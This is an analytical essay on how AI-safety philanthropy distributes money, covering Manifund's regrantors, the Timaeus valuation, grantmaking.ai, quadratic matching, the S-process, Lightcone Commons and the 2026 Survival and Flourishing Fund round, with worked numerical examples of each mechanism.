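Manifund looks for regrantors with good judgement about researchers, plenty of leads from their ordinary work and at least five hours a month to spare. In 2025 it mostly avoided people who could already direct another funder's money. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview Philanthropy, partly because Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000. For 2026 it hopes to invite more professional evaluators, because they also come across projects that are too small or unusual for their employers.

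Regrantors who make promising grants can get more money. Manifund (2026) says $2 million would pay for 10 to 15 regrantors with a starting budget of $100,000 each, plus top-ups for the best. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 people with good records and $50,000 each to 20 others. It also wants employees of AI companies, who may soon be able to sell valuable shares, to pay for part of their own regranting budgets.

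In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away about $2 million in 146 grants. If each spent five hours a month on this work, they spent 780 hours over the year, or only a little over five hours per grant. At $100 an hour, that time would cost $78,000, about 4 per cent of the money they gave away. Manifund did not pay its first regrantors, so the 5 per cent it asks of donors covers administration and little of the work of choosing grants.

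Manifund defends part-time regrantors by arguing that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. This is plausible for someone who supervises young researchers and already knows which of them is short of money. But the advantage shrinks once regrantors have funded the few projects they know well, since they are then part-time evaluators with less help than a foundation's staff. A commenter with experience of the Long-Term Future Fund also preferred a team that averages its votes. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, agreed that this made sense for large grants, but thought speed mattered more below about $20,000.

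The choice of regrantors matters more when they decide on grants alone, and Manifund's first group drew a complaint. It included Rachel Weinberg, who worked for Manifund and had just married Chen. A commenter thought it looked bad to give a young, inexperienced person $50,000 to hand out because of that connection. Chen replied that he and Weinberg each had such a budget mainly to test Manifund's website as users. Weinberg later joined in the first grant to Timaeus, which Manifund now considers its best grant. That doesn't show that her selection was fair. Because Manifund publishes its regrantors and their grants, outsiders could at least see the connection and object.

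### Where the regrantors' money went

According to the dashboard on Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects by June 2026. The 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, accounts for about $2.0 million of this. These were its largest projects:

| Project | Amount | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, which studies the transition to superintelligent AI | $365,000 | 5 |
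| Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney | $150,000 | 1 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 |
| Apart Research, which trains new safety researchers | $115,000 | 4 |
| A feature film about people gradually losing power to AI | $100,000 | 2 |
| AI Digest, which makes interactive explanations of AI | $97,000 | 4 |
| Research on acausal interactions, where agents predict each other without communicating | $80,000 | 3 |
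| A blogging fellowship run by the magazine *Asterisk* | $70,000 | 2 |

Together these eight received $1.112 million, or about 56 per cent of the money. Most grants were much smaller, and about half were for $6,000 or less.

Manifund's index lists each grant's title but not the recipient's legal status, so the amount that went to individuals is an estimate. Of the 146 grants, 43 appear to support one researcher or a few collaborators, for example with an experiment, a career change or a trip to a conference. These total about $360,000, or 18 per cent of the cycle's funding, and average $8,400 each. About $370,000 more went to projects that are hard to classify, including the film, several video makers and the team working on acausal interactions. If all of those count as individuals, the share rises to 37 per cent. The remaining $1.25 million went to organisations and events.

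A donor who gives the programme $100,000 to help independent researchers can therefore expect between $18,000 and $37,000 to reach them. That share is large for a field where the funders most open to newcomers expect to give less than 2 per cent of the total, but smaller than the programme's reputation for funding unknown people might suggest.

Regrantors may have thought the organisations were better. Nanda, for example, asked Forethought to apply and gave it $200,000. But it is also easier to spend a budget on organisations. Marius Hobbhahn had meant his for individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. He gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone, and acknowledged that this wasn't the kind of grant he had intended. Finding enough good individuals to use $25,000 would probably have taken several more conversations.

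### The grant that grew 53-fold

Manifund's best evidence that its regrantors choose well is the $143,200 that four of them gave Timaeus in 2023. *When you donate can matter more than where* calculates that this grant grew 53-fold in value and would now repay everything the regranting programme has spent.

The calculation treats donors as shareholders. It credits Timaeus with $32 million, a fifth of Coefficient Giving's 2026 award to Resolution, the organisation Timaeus merged into. It then divides that amount by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023, nearly all of it from Manifund's regrantors and a $455,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

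Manifund calculates Timaeus's growth in value by dividing one year's fundraising by another's, which works only if Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself each year, as Manifund assumes. If it sold a fifth each year, raising $599,700 would put its value at about $3 million in 2023, and raising $32 million would put it at $160 million in 2026. But the calculation leaves out dilution. After three more rounds, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 investors would have kept only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, of their original stake.

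Part of the $160 million is also uncertain. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much compute the organisation needs.

Giving Timaeus a fifth of the credit is a guess. Resolution lists seven founders, four from Timaeus and three from UK AISI, so a fifth looks cautious. But Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* presents the grant as support for an organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from UK AISI. If Irving was the main reason for the award, Timaeus may deserve less.

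| Resolution's grant | Credit to Timaeus | Later dilution | Growth | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $160 million | 20% | Ignored | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| $108 million | 20% | Ignored | 36 times | $5.2 million |
| $108 million | 20% | Included | 18 times | $2.6 million |
| $108 million | 50% | Included | 46 times | $6.6 million |
| $108 million | 5% | Included | 5 times | $0.7 million |

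These figures measure later fundraising, and the money a charity raises is a cost, even though any of the figures would please an investor. If Resolution had offered to do the same research for $80 million, the formula would have halved the value of Timaeus, although donors would have paid less for the same work. Resolution describes its research as a collection of bets "all of which could fail". Coefficient Giving was its only funder at the start and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation, so the amount reflects one funder's opinion of research that Resolution had not yet done.

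Other funders also kept Timaeus running. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a $1,557,000 grant for its operating expenses, nearly 11 times the $143,200 that Manifund's regrantors gave in 2023. Richardson, who worked for Manifund, thought Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway, and that the early money let it start several months sooner. Its founder, Jesse Hoogland, gives Manifund more credit and is fairly sure that the regrantors' public support helped Timaeus win over later funders. Starting a few months earlier could be very valuable if AI is advancing fast. That is a reason to make grants quickly, but it doesn't justify counting the $143,200 as $7.6 million.

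Manifund also chose this example because it succeeded, and asked Claude to help rank its past grants in hindsight. It argues that a few great successes can justify a programme whose other grants achieve little, which is true in principle and is what start-up investors rely on. But with 201 projects to choose from, one would probably look brilliant even if the regrantors had no special skill. A fairer test would apply the same formula to every grant from 2023 and compare the total with another fund's grants from the same year. Manifund also lists a less dramatic success, its regrantors' $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming. It estimates that this money grew about tenfold, but Apollo had already raised $2 million from larger funders.

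Marcus Abramovitch, one of the four regrantors who backed Timaeus, has tried to measure results more directly. In September 2025 he complained in Manifund's newsletter, *The Fox Says*, that people in AI safety rarely calculate what their money achieves. He started with YouTube channels. He multiplied each video's views by its length and by one third, the share people typically watch, then divided by the cost of making it. He planned to adjust the result for quality. This method measures the viewing time that the money produced, but it can't value a theorem.

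A reader of the Timaeus post suggested a simpler reward for early funders. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gives it $500,000, $50,000 of the larger grant would go back to the small funder, who could use it again. Small funders may hold back when they expect a larger funder to give, which leaves the project waiting for money from both. The refund would give small funders a reason to go first, but it would also reward them for predicting what Coefficient Giving will fund. Manifund, by contrast, tells its regrantors to look for projects that large foundations haven't noticed or can't support.

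### A million dollars in a month

In July 2026 grantmaking.ai tried to distribute $1 million quickly and mostly in public. The donor Anton Makiievskyi funded the round, and Manifund handled the payments. Individuals could apply for $5,000 to $50,000 without a legal entity. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* names three reviewers, Leech, Kidd and Abramovitch, all of whom were already Manifund regrantors. They guaranteed a priority review to anyone who applied by 13 July and aimed to make all decisions by 28 July.

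This schedule was hard to meet with 581 applications. If most of them were waiting on 13 July, the reviewers had to review almost 39 a day. Half an hour on each would have taken 290 hours, or nearly 100 hours per reviewer in two weeks, even if only one person read each application. The 33 successful projects were 6 per cent of applications and received an average of at most $30,300.

Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* page shows that the round has so far paid $557,800 to 18 projects and offered $239,650 to eight more. Seven of the 26 got the full $50,000. One of those seven aims to get Split Personality Training ready for deployment. Florian Dietz had begun developing the method with $3,000 from two regrantors. Smaller awards included $15,000 to formalise mathematical safety research in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and $33,000 for an economist moving into research on AI.

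The first six payments all followed recommendations by Leech. Another grant, for work on preventing the misuse of DNA synthesis, cited Kidd and Abramovitch. In practice, one reviewer's support could be enough, as a regrantor's is. This probably helped the round move quickly and gave unusual ideas a better chance than averaging three scores would have.

Recipients must publish a short progress update every quarter. Applicants had to report any money they received from other funders during the round, which made it less likely that two donors would unknowingly pay for the same work.

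The organisers set aside $100,000 for people who wrote the best comments on applications. Winners could not keep the money but could grant it to projects they chose. This is a sensible way to recruit regrantors, because a person with no reputation can show good judgement in public before anyone trusts them with money. It also gives people a reason to read proposals from strangers. But whoever chooses the winners may mistake confident writing for good judgement, or prefer comments they already agree with. It may take a year or more to learn which comments were right.

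### Whether comments inform or mislead

Comments on a public project page are useful when they tell funders something new. A former colleague can say whether an applicant finishes projects, and a specialist can point out that somebody has already run the proposed experiment. Each person can write a comment once for all funders to read, whereas in a private process each funder has to find such people separately.

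A commenter on the grantmaking.ai round worried that reviewers would instead anchor on the first few comments or on famous names. Suppose that three readers can each tell a good project from a bad one 70 per cent of the time. If they judge independently and the majority decides, they are right about 78 per cent of the time:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If the second and third readers copy the first, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. The page shows three endorsements whether the readers copied or judged independently, so a donor can't tell which they did.

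The commenter suggested collecting reviewers' opinions privately, then recording how they changed after discussion. That would keep the benefit of independent opinions and show whether the discussion improved them. The team replied that it had considered hiding the reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for this round.

Manifund's dashboard shows that four regrantors each gave $10,000 to Transluce, a nonprofit working on public oversight of AI, in March 2026, and that five had supported Forethought a month earlier. The regrantors may have reached the same conclusions independently, or some may have followed a colleague. Joel Becker said that people he works with had heavily influenced his opinion of Lyptus. Relying on colleagues is often a reasonable way to learn about a new group, but it means that his $150,000 grant was not based on his judgement alone.

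The Timaeus example has the same problem. Manifund believes that early public comments from Kidd and another regrantor, Evan Hubinger, helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Those comments may have given the fund's evaluators good information. But if the evaluators were partly relying on Manifund's regrantors, their grant is weaker evidence that the regrantors were right. Support from these first two funders may also have impressed later ones.

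Publishing the reasons behind a grant limits the damage somewhat. Donors can give more weight to "I mentored this person for six months" than to "great team, happy to support". Regrantors often disclose their connections too. When Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone $50,000, she mentioned that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects.

### Quadratic matching

Comments count for more when a respected person writes them. Quadratic matching instead gives influence to the number of people who donate. A sponsor provides a matching pool, members of the public make small gifts, and each project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

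total = (√*g*₁ + √*g*₂ + … + √*g*ₙ)²

Suppose one donor gives $900 to a project. The square root of 900 is 30, and 30² is 900, so the project gets no matching money. If nine people give another project $100 each, the square roots add up to 9 × 10 = 90, and 90² is 8,100. The project receives $8,100, with $900 from the donors and $7,200 from the sponsor. If the pool is too small to cover every match, the sponsor can reduce all the matches in proportion.

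Ordinary matching depends on the amount given, not the number of donors. For example, AI Safety Camp, a training programme, told donors to its Manifund fundraiser that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match every dollar, up to a limit. Under that offer, one gift of $900 would bring in as much matching money as nine gifts of $100.

People tend to give too little to public goods because each donor gets only a small part of the benefit. The quadratic funding formula is meant to correct for this. A project that helps many people a little may attract many small gifts, and the match makes up for what each donor held back. A project that benefits only one person gets no match, since that person can pay for it.

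The formula is easy to exploit. The donor with $900 could draw $7,200 from the pool by opening nine accounts and giving $100 from each. A founder could draw the same amount by giving nine friends $100 each to donate. Collusion can also be less deliberate. Ten founders who like one another's work might agree to donate to each other's projects, which would make every project appear to have broad support.

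Even tiny gifts are valuable to a project that is already popular. In the example, a dollar from one more donor raises the sum of the square roots from 90 to 91 and the total from $8,100 to $8,281, so it attracts $180 of matching money. A project's organizers therefore have a strong reason to ask everyone they know for a dollar.

Identity checks stop a person from using several accounts, but they don't stop friends from coordinating their donations. An organiser can also reduce the match when the same people keep giving to the same projects. But in AI safety, a few hundred people attend the same events and read the same forums, so people who independently support a good project will often look as if they are colluding.

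Independent researchers have a further reason to be wary of quadratic matching, which favours projects with many donors. When a project receives *n* gifts of equal size *g*, its total under the formula is *n*² × *g*. If three specialists each give $300 to an obscure but important experiment, they give $900 and its total is $2,700. If 50 acquaintances each give $5 to a likeable podcast, they give only $250 but its total is $12,500. Quadratic matching makes sense for a shared tool or a local group, because its many users can judge whether it helps them, but it is a poor way to choose technical research that only a handful of people can assess. Giving those people a regranting budget is more useful.

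### Asking for money in public

When Manifund started regranting, it decided to publish each grant's recipient, project description and amount, along with the regrantor's reasons. Chen thought that ideally almost nothing would be private. A public record lets outsiders question a grant, helps regrantors build a reputation and gives recipients something to show the next funder.

One early reader thought that details such as a recipient's medical expenses should be visible only to donors. Another pointed out that public listings expose people with rare names more. Employers who search for John Smith will probably never find his request for rent money, but they could easily find one from someone with a rare name. The second reader suggested making the pages harder to find through search engines, which would protect applicants without hiding anything from donors who use the site.

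Manifund advised people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere, including to the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed. This affects people such as a government employee planning to leave, or a researcher who has found a dangerous weakness in a model. Chen estimated a 30 per cent chance that Manifund would change its policy within a year. The grantmaking.ai round, which he advised, did allow applicants to keep some details private.

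Public listings also let anyone see when a project has raised little money, whereas a committee's rejection is private. On Manifund's *Global catastrophic risks* page, Safe AI Germany at one point showed $560 raised towards a goal of $156,000. Some visitors may take such a low total as a sign that experts looked at the project and disliked it, though often the experts may never have opened the page.

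Regrantors have little time to browse proposals. If 13 regrantors each spend one of their five hours a month reading unsolicited proposals, at ten minutes per proposal, they can read 78 a month in total. The grantmaking.ai round alone attracted more than seven times that many. Manifund expected most regrants to begin with a conversation, and it encourages regrantors to ask friends and colleagues for leads. When Nanda invited Forethought to apply, the public proposal was mainly a record of a grant he already wanted to make.

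An application is more likely to be read in a funding round with a deadline and named reviewers than on a permanent list, because somebody has promised to read each one. But most projects don't begin just before a deadline, and a public page can stay up between rounds. Researchers who use one would do better to contact regrantors than wait to be found. Manifund's dashboard shows what each regrantor has funded and often why, so researchers can send the link to the two or three whose past grants most resemble their project.

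## The S-process: combining several funders' judgements

Two regrantors who like the same project can each hold back in the hope that the other will pay. A committee avoids this by pooling the money first, but then an unusual project has to win a vote or score well on average. The S-process lets several people direct a shared sum without agreeing. Each person estimates how much good an extra dollar to each project would do, and a formula combines these estimates into a single allocation.

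The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process for its grant rounds. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, has financed the fund since 2019. According to Manifund, the fund has organised about $216 million in gifts and grants. Its part-time evaluators, called "recommenders", change from round to round.

For each project, an evaluator draws a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good they expect from each additional dollar. They choose the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between those points. For a researcher who needs $15,000 to leave a job, the curve might stay high up to $15,000 and then drop sharply. For a growing nonprofit, it might decline slowly over a million dollars.

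The evaluators then take turns, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes it. At each turn, a program spends a small part of one evaluator's share on whichever project has the highest remaining value on that evaluator's curves. Money from all the evaluators counts, so if a project already has $20,000, the program reads every evaluator's curve for it from the $20,000 mark onwards.

### Two evaluators and three projects

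Suppose a funder has $60,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, with half each. The table shows, on an invented scale, how much good per dollar each evaluator expects from each successive $10,000.

| Project | Ana: first | Ana: second | Ana: third | Ben: first | Ben: second | Ben: third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 10 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Replication | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
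| Theory | 4 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 5 |

They spend $5,000 at a time. The number in brackets is the value that the evaluator whose turn it is puts on the money.

| Turn | Ana's $5,000 | Ben's $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benchmark (10) | Theory (9) |
| 2 | Benchmark (10) | Theory (9) |
| 3 | Benchmark (8) | Benchmark (7) |
| 4 | Replication (7) | Theory (6) |
| 5 | Replication (7) | Theory (6) |
| 6 | Benchmark (6) | Theory (5) |

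The benchmark gets $25,000, the replication $10,000 and the theory project $25,000. On his third turn Ben pays for part of the benchmark, because he values its second $10,000 at 7 and the theory project's at 6. His contribution completes the benchmark's second $10,000, so he goes back to funding the theory project.

The replication gets its money even though Ben thinks it is nearly worthless. Its average score for the first $10,000 is 4, so a committee that required an average of 5 would have rejected it.

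The result depends only on how each evaluator ranks the possible uses of the next dollar. If Ana doubled all her numbers, she would make the same choice on every turn, so she can't get more money for her favourites by scoring generously, as she could on a committee that averages scores.

Funders weight the evaluators by drawing a curve for each one, as the evaluators do for projects. If the funder in the example trusts Ana more and gives her $40,000 and Ben $20,000, Ana takes two turns for each of Ben's. The benchmark then gets $30,000 and the theory project $20,000, while the replication still gets $10,000.

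The curves also show how each evaluator would spend money beyond the current budget. With another $10,000 split equally, Ana would put her half into the benchmark and Ben would put his into theory. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $34.92 million of Tallinn's money in its 2025 round. After the round, it used its evaluators' curves to suggest further grants that other donors could make, which it published in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

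### Splitting the bill on Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Infrastructure helped develop the S-process software and used it in 2023 for its own round, Lightspeed Grants. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* described an application form that would take one or two hours, a panel of about five evaluators, and Tallinn as the main funder. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the fund's rounds and Lightspeed Grants together came to $21.29 million in the second half of 2023, of which Lightspeed Grants accounted for $9.62 million.

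In July 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure opened the method to other funders as Lightcone Commons. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, explained the rules in the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them if they were the only funder in the round. Funders can rank projects, evaluators or both. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

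Suppose one funder has $10 million and wants a project to receive up to $100,000. Another has $5 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. For the first $100,000, their shares are:

$100,000 × 10 / (10 + 5) = $66,667

$100,000 × 5 / (10 + 5) = $33,333

The funder with $5 million pays the last $50,000 alone, which brings its total to $83,333. It pays more than the funder with twice its budget because it wants the project to grow larger.

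This rule would also have changed the outcome for Ana and Ben. With equal budgets, they would have split the benchmark's first $20,000 equally, although Ana ranked it higher. Ana would then have had enough left to give it another $10,000, for a total of $30,000 to the benchmark and $20,000 to the theory project. When people take turns instead, whoever likes a project most tends to reach it first and pay for most of it.

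Proportional shares are easy to understand, but they depend on what counts as a funder's budget. Lightcone Commons counts only what people give in that round. If the funder with $10 million gave half of it elsewhere, it would owe $50,000 of the first $100,000 instead of $66,667, without being any poorer or less interested in the project.

Funders pay a 5 per cent fee on top of their grants. Lightcone Commons keeps 3 per cent, and the evaluators get 2 per cent of the money that funders direct through them. On the $150,000 grant, Lightcone Commons gets $4,500 and the evaluators get $3,000. Habryka lowers the fees for funders who give large amounts.

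Anyone with a reasonable chance of giving at least $50,000 in a round can join, read the applications and most of the evaluations, and leave without donating. Habryka suggests spending about ten hours to choose which evaluators to follow, or 50 to choose projects directly. A funder who brings a trusted evaluator may need only two or three hours. All of these take far less work than starting a foundation, but ten hours is not much time to decide which evaluators to trust with several million dollars.

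Applicants have to describe their project, what they would do with the money, who is involved and some practical details. They can edit their answers after submitting them. Lightcone Commons also imports applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so a researcher who applied there may be considered again without writing anything new. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, individuals are eligible, and the organisation will act as their fiscal sponsor if their work qualifies as charitable.

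### Advance grants

A round takes months, so both organisations also let chosen people pay some applicants early. Lightcone Commons calls them direct grantors. Each gets a budget from a funder, much like a Manifund regrantor, and can approve grants alone.

Suppose a direct grantor pays a researcher $10,000 now. If the next round allocates $30,000 to the project, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the researcher gets the other $20,000. If the round allocates only $4,000, the grantor recovers $4,000 and the researcher gets nothing more. If it allocates nothing, the researcher keeps the $10,000 and the grantor's budget is $10,000 smaller.

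The grantor is in the same position as Wong was before Nanda paid for her experiments. The money has been spent, and the grantor gets it back only if somebody with a budget likes what it bought. But any loss comes out of a grants budget, not the grantor's own money, so the grantor can take risks that would be reckless for a researcher living on savings. Unlike the holder of an impact certificate, the grantor can't make a personal profit.

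A good record makes a small budget go much further. If a grantor starts with *B*, spends everything each round and recovers a fraction *q* of it, the grants add up over time to:

*B* + *qB* + *q*²*B* + … = *B* / (1 − *q*)

With $100,000 and a recovery rate of 70 per cent, the grantor eventually gives away about $333,000. At 90 per cent the total is $1 million. Funders can speed this up by adding to the budgets of grantors whose choices turned out well. Habryka also encourages funders to refund part of a grant that narrowly missed the cut, since otherwise grantors would have reason to avoid borderline projects.

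Reimbursement within a few months allows much less hindsight than the retroactive prizes described earlier. The evaluators may see some early results, but they mostly judge the same plan the grantor saw. A grantor who wants a larger budget therefore has reason to learn to predict what the evaluators will like, which is useful only to the extent that the evaluators are right.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's version is called a Speculation Grant. About 40 "Speculators" each have $400,000 to $500,000, for a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the Speculators, some of whom stay anonymous. Organisations that fill in the application form are automatically considered for a Speculation Grant, and most of those approved get the money within a month. The next round then repays the Speculators' budgets.

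The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees an evaluation only to applicants who have received a Speculation Grant. Evaluators can add other applicants, but more than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. For the 2026 main round, applications closed on 22 April and Speculators had until 6 May to approve them.

One enthusiastic Speculator out of 40 is therefore enough to get an applicant into the round. This helps unusual projects if Speculators read widely, but an applicant whom none of them notices is unlikely to reach the evaluators. Lightcone Commons dropped the requirement, so a direct grant there only brings the money sooner.

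### The 2026 rounds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund published the results of its 2026 main round on 30 September. After revisions, Manifund counted $63.13 million in 115 grants to 114 organisations, about $1.4 million below its count two weeks earlier. The fund had estimated $14 million to $28 million. Much of the increase came from Dustin Moskovitz, who is paying $29.03 million, while Tallinn is paying $34.10 million.

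The fund had divided its evaluators into three tracks. Those in the Freedom Track looked for ways to avoid concentrations of authority, and those in the Fairness Track looked for ways to use AI to help people with little power.

| Track | Estimate beforehand | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
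| "Synthetic Mean Recommender" | none | $10.40 million |

The last row seems to be an artificial evaluator that averages the real ones. The Freedom Track received nearly eight times the top of its estimate. With three evaluators planned for that track and six for the main one, the average Freedom evaluator directed more than $10 million and the average main-track evaluator about $2.2 million. The S-process allows this because funders decide how much to send through each evaluator, whatever budget the organisers announced. A few people's rankings determined where about half of the money went, though all the evaluators may have had a say.

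None of this money could go directly to an individual, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires independent researchers to have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply. Some do get funded this way, but the average grant was about $549,000, 35 times what the Manifund applicant mentioned earlier requested for six months. The fund also requires recipients to release their work as open source by default, except where publication would defeat the purpose.

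Lightcone Commons first expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its opening round. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it, Moskovitz offered about $5 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which was closing, offered about $2 million. By 1 November the expected total had grown to about $45 million. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and posted a report on them. Manifold Markets, one of the recipients, announced a $275,000 grant.

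The $45 million is an expected total with no separate figure for individuals, so it doesn't show how much reached independent researchers. Even a tenth would be $4.5 million, about 12 times the $360,000 that Manifund's regrantors clearly gave to individuals in their 2025 cycle. The rules make grants to independent researchers easier than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's do, since a researcher can apply without finding a sponsor first. The Corrigibility Research Fund's applicants, mostly individuals, also use the platform.

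Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund waited 23 weeks between the deadline and the announcement. Lightcone Commons planned to take two months and now hopes to hold a round every month. Its second round was due to close in mid-December, so it is too early to tell whether it can keep that pace with the thousands of applications Habryka expects.

### Letting somebody else pay

A funder can save money by pretending to like a project less than it does. In the earlier example, the funder with $5 million owes $33,333 of the first $100,000. If it ranks the project so low that it never pays, the other funder has to cover the whole $100,000 or let the project shrink.

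Suppose the smaller funder thinks the project at $100,000 is worth as much as $60,000 of its other giving. By ranking honestly, it gains $60,000 − $33,333 = $26,667. By hiding its interest, it gains the full $60,000 if the other funder pays, and nothing if the project fails for lack of money. Hiding is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the other funder pays is greater than:

$26,667 / $60,000 = 44 per cent

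A funder whose priorities are well known is the easiest to exploit in this way. Tallinn has published his, so readers can guess which projects he is likely to support even if no one else does.

Lightcone Commons makes this harder by letting funders see one another's rankings. Whenever a funder changes its final allocation, the others may change theirs in response, and the round ends only when everyone has approved the result. If they keep revising without reaching agreement, Habryka can propose a compromise or remove a funder. The funders also expect to meet again in the next round, and an evaluator who praises a project in writing but ranks it near the bottom will have to explain the difference.

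These safeguards should work among eight or ten funders who know each other. They would be weaker among a hundred, because a funder who hides its interest looks the same as one who isn't interested. Small grants are fairly safe in any case. On a request for $15,520, the smaller funder would save only about $5,200 by hiding its interest, which hardly justifies the risk of losing the project.

### How evaluators earn their 2 per cent

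If funders give $45 million through evaluators at the standard rate, the 2 per cent comes to $900,000, or an average of $60,000 for each of the 15 evaluators Lightcone Commons had confirmed. Habryka asks new evaluators for at least 60 to 80 hours in their first round, including time to learn the system. At that minimum they would earn $750 to $1,000 an hour. The real rate is probably much lower, since many work longer, large funders get discounts and Lightcone waived its fees for the Long-Term Future Fund. Still, the pay is enough to attract people who would never take a foundation job, and the field is short of evaluators.

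Paying evaluators by volume gives them a reason to attract as much money as possible, and they may attract more by telling rich funders what they already believe than by telling them they are wrong. Funders can check the evaluators' written reasoning and move their money elsewhere, but they are likely to be more convinced by arguments that support their own views.

Paying evaluators a percentage also makes small grants unattractive to them. An evaluator earns $20,000 for directing $1 million, whether it all goes to one organisation or to 67 researchers who need $15,000 each. If the organisation takes 60 hours to assess and each researcher takes ten, as in the earlier example, the evaluator earns about $333 an hour for the large grant and $30 for the small ones. Habryka himself writes that many of the most effective grants are small. A flat fee for each careful review, on top of the percentage,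 would give evaluators more reason to read small applications.

### The same readers and the same fortunes

As with comments on a public listing, several evaluators are better than one only if they don't all make the same mistakes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz among its evaluators, and both are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Commons' evaluators also include Habryka and Parikh, who both managed the Long-Term Future Fund, and Lundin, who runs its successor. Habryka selects most of the evaluators. An applicant whom one fund has turned down may have the same person read the application at another.

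Lack of time probably makes evaluators' mistakes more alike. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its evaluators to spend about 30 hours on a round with more than 200 applications, or at most about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had worked well beyond the required hours in two earlier rounds but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely on rules of thumb. One obvious rule of thumb is to trust familiar names, which are the same for most evaluators in a small field.

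The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes evaluators at least skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, whereas Lightcone Commons lets them ignore subjects they don't understand. Lightcone Commons evaluators should therefore give a better reading to the few applications they choose. But if none of the 15 evaluators knows a project's subject, the project may get no expert reader. Such gaps are easy to fill once somebody notices them, because evaluators can recommend people who never applied and funders can bring in their own evaluators.

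The funders may also share a financial weakness. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), Manifund's co-founder suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI. He asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported that Claude estimated the chance at 10 per cent, though that person would have guessed higher. Splitting a project's funding between two funders doesn't protect it if the same crash hits both. Another person Chen consulted thought the money might matter much less after such a crash, presumably because slower progress in AI would leave more time for safety work.

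### Grants that nobody can block

Evaluators who think a project is harmful can rank it last, but they can't take away money that others give it. A ranking only records how much people want to pay, as does an impact certificate, whose price can't fall below zero. Lightcone Commons deliberately offers no veto. Its charity and company may refuse to handle a payment, but the funder can still send the money directly.

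With many evaluators, it becomes more likely that at least one will back a bad project. Suppose each of the 15 has a 5 per cent chance of failing to see that a project is dangerous. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one recommends it is:

1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 54 per cent

The same arithmetic helps a brilliant project that only one evaluator in 20 would appreciate. This is the method's main attraction for unconventional researchers, and a veto would remove much of it. A recommendation also needs a funder willing to follow that evaluator. Written objections from the other 14 may deter the funder, but a funder who finds them unconvincing can still go ahead.

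Nathan Young, another Lightcone Commons evaluator, raised a related worry in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026). He senses that the field may be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting much like 2022", and asked for examples of harmful grants from that time. He would like somebody to set up a way to report problems in the community, but doesn't know how to do this without discouraging people from speaking or acting freely. Chen suggested an "AI safety court" that could judge allegations on behalf of several organisations.

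The Survival and Flourishing Fund's experience shows how difficult it is to add such checks partway through a round. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, consulted a panel of nine outside organisations about 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. Each organisation could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. The company says that the panel had no power to decide, and that it had wrongly told people in earlier messages that the panel could approve or veto grants.

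On 9 September its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, wrote in a statement quoted by Manifund that the 2026 process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". He also said the company had not facilitated some grants its evaluators recommended. It does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI.

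On 3 October the fund publicly withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher. It said that after the announcement on 30 September it had learned of public statements by him that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest of the recommended sum.

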